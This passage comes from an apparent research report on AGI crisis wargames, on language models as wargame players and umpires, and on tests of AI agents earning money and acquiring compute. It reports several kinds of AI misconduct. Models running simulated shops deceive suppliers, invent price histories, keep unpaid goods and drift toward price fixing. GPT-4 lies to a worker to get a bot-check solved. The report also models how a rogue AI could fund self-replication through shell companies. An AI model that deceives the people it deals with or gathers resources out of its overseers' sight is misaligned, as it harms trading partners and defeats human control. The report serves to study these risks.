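RAND's team made the exercise short so that they could repeat it with many kinds of people. Smith and colleagues argue that no single group is likely to think of everything that matters, because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. Someone from the Treasury may ask what a shutdown would do to banks, while a military officer may worry about an enemy exploiting the confusion. Smith and colleagues also expect AI policy to develop mostly through responses to particular crises, so they would rather help officials prepare for many crises than work out one policy in advance.

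The format suits busy people. A former deputy secretary may agree to a two-hour meeting but probably not to a week-long game with a rulebook. RAND's decision to use several groups also seems justified, because only one group noticed the problem with communications. With a single group, the analysts would most likely have missed it.

The drawback is that each group gets little time to think. In a group of 12, each person has about ten minutes to speak, before subtracting the briefings and the facilitator's questions. In that time, participants can say that the government needs a plan for shutting down robots, but they can't write one or find out why it would fail. The four sessions used about 100 hours of participants' time, which would have been enough for one ten-hour game with ten people, including someone to play the AI and an umpire to decide what each response achieved. Such a game would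 show more about the consequences of decisions, but only for one group, and very few senior officials would be likely to come.

Four groups are too few to show how often officials would blame China or cooperate with it, and Smith and colleagues don't try to estimate this. They plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving participants a way to trace the attack quickly or describing infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. If groups with better information agreed sooner or chose more compatible responses, that would be some evidence that the investment was worthwhile. To learn whether it would also slow the AI, the designers would have to make the second turn depend on the first.

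### The rest of the series

Robot Insurgency is a small part of RAND's work with this format. By October 2025, Girven had reported 52 sessions of nine scenarios, taking more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, with averages of about six sessions per scenario and 13 or 14 people per session. *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports that RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations.

Later scenarios moved further from an AI acting on its own. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus that someone had designed with AI. The most important need to emerge was better disease surveillance and early warning. Participants worried about losing time before anyone noticed the danger, a stage of the crisis that Robot Insurgency skips.

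The newest and largest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), covers 26 sessions on economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. It concludes that such disruption could outpace every tool the government now has for responding. In nearly every session, participants warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Because the scenarios assumed severe disruption, the number of sessions adds little evidence that it will happen, but it is stronger evidence that people in government, business and civil society consider today's safety nets too weak to cope with such disruption.

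Exercises like these can also make a danger seem better established than it is. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were preparing for "the day after" a major disaster, probably a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) compares this with thirty years of warnings about cyberattacks. Lawson argues that in such stories catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless the story frightens officials into acting sooner. The press then reports the scenario as though it were evidence of the threat.

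RAND's exercise partly fits this description. Its designers expect policy to develop mainly through crises, and participants in two groups wanted to prevent a panic. But Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and don't estimate how likely the attack is. Lawson's criticism would apply to anyone who cited the AI's spread within a week as a finding of the exercise.

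## Wargames in which language models play or umpire

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive, so organisers rarely repeat them often enough to show how likely each outcome is. The 43 games in the main study of Intelligence Rising took almost four years. An outcome with a 50% chance could easily occur anywhere from two to eight times in ten games, but in a thousand games it would almost always occur between 450 and 550 times. Nobody can run a thousand games with senior officials, so some organisers want language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to replace the players, the umpire or both.

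Eli Lifland, who has helped run the AI Futures Project's exercise, described its limits to Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes. According to Sentinel's post *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, the rules and printouts took about a month of work, the team had no expert to play the Chinese government, and players forgot important possibilities. Varying the starting situation or the speed of takeoff also took effort, which may be why the standard game uses only one pace. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI could make games cheaper and their analysis more rigorous. A few seminars at the US Army War College have already used language models to speed up rulings, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026).

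Computers have played wargames for decades, but mostly ones with fixed moves and rules. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorts the games by how much freedom players have to invent moves and umpires have to decide outcomes. In chess, neither has any. In some older military games, players could only move pieces on a map, but the umpire could decide freely what happened. A game about an AI gathering resources needs both kinds of freedom, because nobody can list in advance every way to make money or everything that could go wrong. Language models made it practical to automate such games.

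### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe is free software from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe a game as follows:

1. The organiser writes a scenario, or gives a model a short description to expand. The model can also suggest who the main players should be and prepare surprise developments.
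2. The organiser gives each player a persona, a short text describing its goals or outlook.
3. Each turn, the software sends every player the record of the game so far, its persona and a question about what it will do. The player answers in ordinary prose. If several players form a team, one of them merges their answers.
4. Another model acts as umpire. It receives all the plans, with an instruction to combine them into a story of what happens over the next month, including unexpected consequences.
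5. The software adds this story to the record and starts the next turn.
6. Afterwards, the organiser can question a chatbot about the game, for instance about whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

A person can take over any of these roles. When a model is the umpire, its worst faults are repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that no player made. It also gives no odds and rolls no dice, so if its story has a bank open an account for a shell company, nobody can tell whether the model treated this as almost certain or as a lucky break.

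Hogan and Brennen first tried the software on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about accidents involving AI. Participants draw a random incident and then a series of complications, and explain how they would respond to each. In the published example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger, and its employees are furious that they learned about it from the news. One model played the whole management team and proposed an apology, an investigation, a possible recall and open meetings with staff. The simulation took less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small human group.

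The answers are sensible but read like a public relations checklist. Hogan and Brennen didn't compare them with the answers of human groups, and the exercise has no umpire to decide whether the plan works. The trial therefore shows that the software runs quickly, but not that a company would behave this way.

In Hogan and Brennen's second trial, which had an umpire, the leaders of two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both wanted a province that had just declared independence. A "dove" persona aimed to avoid war under any circumstances, and a "hawk" persona put national goals first even if they required starting a war. Hogan and Brennen ran each combination 20 times, with a single turn representing one year. Two doves fought in one run, a dove and a hawk in four, and two hawks in 14.

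The difference between doves and hawks is clear but unsurprising, since the hawks had explicit permission to start a war. Hogan and Brennen warn against giving much weight to the raw probabilities. Chance alone could explain the gap between one war and four.

### Games that mix people and models

In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA used Snow Globe to give human players AI assistants. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in the CIA's journal that December. Six people worked on a geopolitical crisis, each with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose from six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist, and used the assistants to look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

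The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three quarters said that the assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered, and everyone who answered thought it seemed accurate. Probably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three quarters of six isn't a whole number. It is also easy to seem accurate about fictional countries. The new suggestions are the more useful result, because players in human games often overlook possibilities.

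In a November 2025 game run by George Mason University's National Security Institute, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the five-turn game, in which a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's instructions weighted Russia's priorities and institutions and penalised escalation. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but didn't rewrite it.

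When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. This response split the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia judged the model's mixture of deniable pressure and legal argument realistic.

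They also thought this Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of humiliation, and it raised the pressure in small steps almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to the models' tendency to produce measured, consensus-style answers. The model also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian gas shipments that Poland doesn't receive.

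The simulated Russia also had no corruption, broken equipment or garbled orders, so every plan went smoothly. The same flaw would distort any estimate of how fast an AI could gain power. If the front man it hires always turns up on time and the chips it rents always work, the AI will gain power too quickly in every run.

No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the game doesn't show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than the usual alternative.

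### Do models decide as people do?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of language models with experts. In it, 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds worked in 48 teams to advise the US President on a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and killed Chinese sailors. They could choose any of 21 actions across the two moves.

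Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, 80 times in each configuration. In each game, one model wrote the discussion for all six members of a team. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the human experts and each model chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, the oldest model, but on only 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

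Some differences between the models and the experts could change the course of a crisis. All three models were more likely than the experts to increase arms production. The briefing normally listed the President's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Including this list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. In the models' simulated discussions, players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions.

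This seems to conflict with Snow Globe's results, where hawks fought much more than doves. The instructions may explain the difference. Snow Globe told each player what to aim for and whether war was acceptable, while Lamparth and colleagues gave a single model descriptions of people's characters and had it write those people. Models may be better at following a goal than at working out what a certain kind of person would do.

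These models are old, but a comparison of newer ones with human players didn't find much better agreement. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four crisis games that students at US universities had played. Players chose from menus of three to six actions. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Random picks from these menus would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models matched the students about as often as chance would.

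That comparison may be unfair to the models. The students saw and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas a model given the published prompt has to choose for both rounds in a single answer. Only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. The students also weren't experts, so a choice that differs from theirs isn't necessarily a mistake.

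For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three language models played only each other. Deadlines had a large effect on which models won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. These are small numbers, but they suggest that in an exercise about speed, telling a model how many months remain could change how boldly it plays, and so how fast the AI in the game appears to grow.

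*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a commentary on Payne's experiment, calls it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as evidence about people. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. They also suspect that models escalate readily because public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve and says much less about how to back down. They would rather use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and search the notes afterwards.

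### Models as umpires

Language models are rather inconsistent umpires. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on 378 moves from nine runs of an exercise about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A player states the odds that a move will work, the umpire turns these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the move succeeds. Epstein kept the moves and die rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

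Under the original rules, the odds a player claims for a move set the target for the roll, which is then adjusted for the number of reasons listed for and against the move. Epstein compared this method with letting models adjust the rulebook's target, letting models set their own, and using a panel of four models. When one player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10, the move succeeded under the original rules but failed when Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target.

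Epstein also ran the same models twice on the same moves. Between runs, 3 to 6 percent of results changed when the models started from the rulebook's target, and 14 to 16 percent changed when they set their own targets. The latter is almost as many as changed when Epstein replaced one company's model with another's. Organisers who want consistent rulings should therefore give a model a rule to start from, although the rulings can still be wrong.

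Every umpire gave the moves a higher chance of success than the players did. The players gave their own moves a 59 percent chance on average, while the models' rulings implied 67 to 77 percent. The figure under the rulebook was 74 percent, perhaps because players listed more reasons for their moves than against them. The panel's members could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. That lack of doubt is worrying for questions such as whether a bank would notice a shell company run by an AI.

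Changing the umpire made little difference to the total number of successes, because most changes cancelled out. It mattered more for conclusions that depended on a few moves. For example, the next generation of AI agents took up the work of the agents behind the attack in six of nine games under the rules and in all nine under the panel, but this finding depended on only 15 rulings. An AI's growth could depend on even fewer, because one refused bank account or one early discovery might end it.

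Epstein works for the Long Game Project, which built the exercise. No human umpires ruled on the same moves, so the experiment shows how much the rulings vary but not which ones are right.

### What a thousand runs would add

Suppose an organiser ran the shell-company game from the start of this report thousands of times, with models as players and umpire. The AI needs ten successes and makes one attempt every three months. If the true chance of success is 59 percent, the figure from Epstein's players, the AI needs about 51 months on average. If the umpire used the panel's more generous 75 percent, the games would give an average of about 40 months.

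More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it any closer to 51. For the average of many independent runs:

typical error² = shared error² + (spread between runs² ÷ number of runs)

The shared error here is about 11.5 months, and dice luck adds a spread of about 6 months. One run would typically miss the true average by 13 months, ten runs by a little under 12, and a thousand by 11.5. The organiser could then report 40 months with a margin of less than two weeks and still be almost a year out, so the forecast would look much more trustworthy than it was.

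A lenient umpire is only one possible source of shared error. Brennan and colleagues report that the small model Mistral 7B tended to recommend diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. If it played the banks and police, they might keep negotiating with a rogue AI in every run. Matlin and colleagues list other problems, including models that tell users what they want to hear, lose track of long games or behave differently after small changes in the instructions. They think the risks grow when AI is both player and umpire, partly because people then see less of what happens.

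Using models from several companies would remove errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they all share. They may share quite a few, because they learned from much of the same text. Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed with each other slightly more than with the students. In Epstein's test, models from four companies together were still more generous than the players.

The only way to find a shared error is to compare the games with something outside them. In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to descriptions of 496 historical crises, but this may be a weak test because the models have probably read about the outcomes of many of those crises. Defense One (2025) argues that AI in wargames is safest on familiar topics, where people can check the results, and riskiest on poorly understood ones, which would include an AI secretly building a fortune.

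Repetition is more useful for making comparisons and finding possibilities. An organiser could run 500 games in which cloud providers share warnings with each other and 500 in which they don't. If the AI takes twice as long in the first set, the umpire's general leniency is unlikely to explain the difference, although its beliefs about cloud providers still could. In three of a thousand runs, the AI might find a route that no human player had thought of. People could then investigate whether the route would work, even though its frequency in the games doesn't show how likely it is in reality.

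### When a model plays the AI

Panda and Reddie's objection is weaker when the character is an AI. A model is very different from a president, but it may resemble a misaligned AI more than any human player does. It can read the game's entire record and write plans for a hundred shell companies in a few minutes. This would help with the problem of playing a character smarter than the player, though today's models would still be playing something more capable than they are.

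However, a model playing a role may not act as it would with real money and real opportunities. Matlin and colleagues note that training models to be helpful and harmless can make them poor at playing adversaries. A model might therefore play a rogue AI too gently. It might also copy the rogue AIs in films and novels, which tend to be more dramatic than a careful system would be. Either tendency would affect all the runs.

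If models also play the banks, investigators and rival companies, the speed of the AI's growth depends on the models' predictions of how people would react, and Panda and Reddie's objection applies in full. It might be better for a model to play the AI and for people who have worked in banking or fraud investigation to play its opponents. That would bring back much of the cost of human games, so organisers could run dozens of games but not thousands.

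No published wargame appears to have had a language model play an AI system trying to build up money and computing power. Epstein's exercise includes future AI agents as one of its seven roles, but a script determined their moves in the runs he studied, and the game was mainly about what investigators could prove.

Sentinel's own tool, grim, is a chatbot that runs catastrophe games for human players, who usually play as themselves. A player types an action, one model lists possible outcomes with weights, the software picks one at random, and another model continues the story. An organiser could adapt grim to let a model choose an AI's moves, and the written weights would at least show the odds the umpire used. But success would still be much easier in the game than in reality, because the model would only have to describe actions such as earning a million dollars.

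## Tests in which AI systems try to earn money and obtain computing power

Some researchers have given real AI systems money and tools and recorded how much the systems earned. These tests cover only small parts of what role-players imagine, but an umpire could use the results in place of some guesses.

In an early test in 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself before the model was released. The center's testing team later became the research group METR. The testers found that GPT-4 couldn't do either effectively, although it claimed to have poor eyesight and got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest. More recent tests report results as amounts of money, which are more useful to an umpire than knowing only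 that a model failed.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, began with a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find products, email suppliers, set prices and arrange restocking. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the business's net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

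Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. One person who had never seen the task finished with $844 after working on it for five hours. GPT-4o lost money and ended with $335.

Results varied widely around these averages. Claude sold nothing in at least one run. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. As a result, much of its net worth was unsold goods, which would be much less useful than cash to an AI that needed to pay for computing power.

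Claude's shortest run failed because the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't stock the machine. It announced that the business was closing and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee continued. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

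The current version of the test lasts a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page about the benchmark, it also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Models still start with $500. These are some of the averages, over five or six runs, from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

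| Model | Average balance after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Early in 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, more than its main rivals at the time. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost doubled that. But newer models don't always do better, since Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model. That is an estimate of what is possible rather than what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

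GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much in a year, but a wargame that applied this growth rate to larger sums would be misleading, because a single vending machine has a limited number of customers. At that rate, almost five doublings a year, the AI in the shell-company game would go from $2 million to $2 billion in about two years. GPT-6 Astra's profit came to only about $41 a day. If it had started with $2 million, the machine would still have earned it about $15,000 in a year, a gain of less than 1 percent. To earn $1 billion a year this way, it would need about 67,000 machines and people to fill them.

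How fast an AI gains resources depends on whether it can expand a business, which a test with one vending machine can't show. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, examines how performance changes with the size of the business. Most of the similar tests it surveys cover a single shop, though one has up to four online stores sharing a warehouse.

The models have also become less honest when running shops. In the September runs, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar behaviour in Opus 5, which made up rival suppliers' quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors. It recognised at one point that price fixing could be illegal,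 but later moved towards it anyway.

This is worrying evidence about how models behave when told to make money, but weaker evidence that cheating is profitable, because a real supplier could stop deliveries, sue, or warn other suppliers. A trick that raises profits in a simulated year might close a real business within weeks.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without the model knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

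The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the model didn't take the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one, stopped when an employee pointed out the problem, and started again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too eager to agree.

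The company then switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave them better tools, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes this second phase, reports that weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared by December 2025. One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Adding a second AI as chief executive probably didn't help. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

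The agents still depended on people to approve purchases, deliver goods and step in when customers tricked an agent. One employee had nearly persuaded the agents to sign a type of onion contract that a 1958 US law bans when a colleague told them about the law. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire a guard for less than California's minimum wage.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The AI started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that it went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock.

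The contrast between the two offices is some of the best available evidence about how opposition affects an AI's earnings. The comparison is imperfect because the reporters tried the setups from both phases, and Anthropic's staff had also played tricks for months before they began to tire of it. The reporters also wanted free snacks and a good story, whereas a bank's fraud department would want to close the account. Still, a few dozen determined customers could ruin a business that a more forgiving group might have kept going.

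*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs' office experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but mixed up their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

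The founders appear to have been right. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found the shop "limping along" in its first weeks, with many candles and no price tags. In September, Slashdot linked to a local reporter's account of a visit, under a headline about a store with no customers that was losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive about a café in Stockholm, but covers little more than its first two weeks. Curious visitors could easily fill a new café for that long, and a busy café can still lose money.

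Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is the test closest to what a misaligned AI would have to do. Models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. By early December 2026, eight of these businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The benchmark is new, and many human businesses also lose money at first. But these models have to find their own customers, which seems much harder than in the vending simulation, where a formula supplies them.

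AI systems may still be able to earn money despite these results. Companies already pay a great deal for AI that writes software, and the freelance programming in the shell-company example would be closer to the models' strengths than selling candles. The shop tests measure general business sense, so they may underestimate what an AI could earn by sticking to what it does best. The models are also told to make a profit openly, so the tests don't measure what a system would earn if it had to hide who it was.

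### Raising money in the AI Village

AI Village is a project in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, work together on open-ended goals while the public watches. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The agents' first goal, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could.

AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* reports that four AI agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, or about $13 per agent per day. It attributes the donations to the agents' Twitter campaigns and direct appeals. The agents struggled with email forms and file sharing, and tended to write documents about coordinating the work when they should have been asking for donations.

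The organisers repeated the exercise in 2026 with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the low total mainly to a loss of public interest, since most of the 2025 donations had come from people following the project. Followers could also join the agents' chat and help in 2025 but not in 2026, when the agents mostly advertised to other AIs. On one small blogging site for AI agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

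One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), explained in a progress report, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, that they also had to follow a rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. That rule would make fundraising hard for any human too.

The 74 percent fall is therefore very weak evidence about the models' abilities. The newer models produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, which Tekofsky considers more impressive than the previous year's work. An umpire who looked only at the totals would conclude that better AI raises less money. Comparing the models would require giving the old and new ones the same audience and rules, and running both groups several times.

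### From income to computing power and more copies

In 2024, METR analysed how AI systems might support themselves and multiply. An AI would earn money, spend it on compute, and use the compute to run more copies of itself, which would also earn money. The growth rate depends on how much each copy earns compared with what it costs to run.

Suppose each copy of an AI system costs $500 a month to run (these figures are invented). If each copy earns $400 a month, the system runs out of money however many copies it has. If each earns $600, every five copies can pay for a sixth, and the number of copies doubles in about four months. At $1,000, it doubles every month. A fairly small error in estimating income can therefore change the forecast from no growth to very fast growth. Income per copy would probably also fall as more copies competed for the same customers, and could stop once somebody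 began closing the copies' accounts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test some of the skills an AI would need to earn money and obtain computing power. In early 2023, the best model had a success rate below 5 percent across 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent on the same tasks. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at the later stages of running copies of themselves and keeping them going. The scores cover only models released by October 2025, so they exclude every model in the table above.

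The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and UK AISI considers current systems unlikely to succeed at the whole process in the real world. It has found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. Its summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could succeed outside the test.

Such scores are also hard to use in a game because an AI's chance of completing a plan depends on whether it can retry failed steps. If a plan has four steps and the AI has an independent 60 percent chance at each, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time. If it can try each step up to three times, its chance rises to 77 percent. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether a failed attempt alerts anyone. A laboratory can measure the 60 percent, but it can't easily measure how a bank would react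 to a strange application or whether the bank would tell others.

### Replacing an umpire's guess

Suppose a player announces that the AI will start an online business. Organisers could set the odds of success by having a current model attempt a similar task many times before the game and using the share of attempts that succeeded.

To decide how much money the AI makes or loses, the umpire could pick one of the recorded runs at random and use the model's profit or loss from that run. This is better than using the average, because a business that thrives and one that never sells anything would lead to very different games.

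Most published tests have too few runs to estimate the success rate precisely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs of the original Vending-Bench. Like Yudkowsky's three wins in five games, this result is consistent with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent. In the shell-company game, where the AI needs ten successes and gets one attempt every three months, it would take an average of 32 to 200 months to succeed, depending on where in that range the true rate lies. If 30 of 50 runs succeeded, the range would narrow to about 46 to 74 percent, or 41 to 65 months. Fifty runs are feasible, since most runs of the original test took five to ten hours and needed no human players.

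Organisers could also use the tests to check their umpires. Before a game, they could describe Andon Market to each umpire without revealing what happened, and ask how likely it was to make a profit within three months. They could also ask how likely success was in 50 other real attempts by AI systems to do something useful. If the umpires gave those attempts an average chance of 70 percent and only 20 succeeded, the umpires were too optimistic, and the organisers could lower the odds of success in the game. This check would be especially useful for the language models that Epstein tested as umpires, which were more optimistic than the players.

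Even well-measured odds from these tests would only partly apply to a wargame, because the tests involve small sums. A bank that ignores an account with $15,000 in it may look closely at one with $15 million. But a richer AI could hire an accountant and a lawyer, so larger sums might make some steps easier.

The AI systems in these tests also had a lot of help. People signed Luna's lease and provided its $100,000, and Andon Labs' staff stacked the shelves in Anthropic's office. An AI working in secret would have to find its own front man, who might steal from it. The tests include customers who haggle and suppliers who cheat, but nobody has the job of finding the AI and shutting it down. A wargame that took its odds directly from such tests would probably let the AI gain resources too fast.

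Organisers could reduce this error by using test results only for the AI's skills and having human players act as its opponents. A test result could determine whether the AI's business is good enough to attract customers, and the player representing the bank could then decide whether to freeze its account. Umpires would still have to judge some of what followed, but they would no longer have to guess how well a current model can run a business.

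The measurements also go out of date within months. Odds based on Opus 4.6 at the start of 2026 would have been far too low for GPT-6 Astra by September, at least in the simulation. If a game is set in 2028, the organisers have to guess how much better the models will be by then, so the AI's speed in the game again depends partly on an assumption. They could play the game once with today's measured odds and once with odds for a much more capable model, then compare how quickly the AI reached its first billion dollars.

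## How well role-play and wargames have predicted real events

Tests of real AI systems can replace some of an umpire's guesses about what an AI can do. They help much less with predicting how people would respond, for which a wargame relies on players who pretend to be bankers, generals or presidents. Researchers can check how well such role-play predicts real decisions by asking people to act out a real conflict without telling them how it ended.

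### Acting out other people's disputes

When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, acted out how the new companies would behave. The result differed so much from their beliefs about the market that they ignored it. A manager later told the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that the role-play had been right and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

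Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role-play with two other methods on six real conflicts, using some cases and results from his colleague J. Scott Armstrong. Participants received a short description of each conflict, usually with the names changed, and a list of three to six possible decisions. In the first of the other methods, which Green calls unaided judgement, participants chose the decision they thought most likely. In the second, experts in game theory made predictions from the same material. Game theory is the mathematical study of how parties choose when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. Green emailed 558 addresses to find these experts, and 21 sent predictions.

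A third set of participants, mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each read a description of one role and then a description of the conflict. In a pay dispute at a hospital, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators, and one played a mediator whom the others had to accept if they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes. They wore name badges and usually negotiated for 45 minutes to an hour. Afterwards they marked the option closest to what they had decided or, if time ran out, what they thought they would have decided.

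Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. Green (2005) responded in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to forecast and dropping one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

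| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and the government, over financial support | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over selling its goods | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
| Two US telephone companies, over a takeover | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
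| Managers at a steel company, over building new plants | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates in 1975 | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
| Nurses and hospital managers, over pay | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| Average | 28% | 31% (354) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) |

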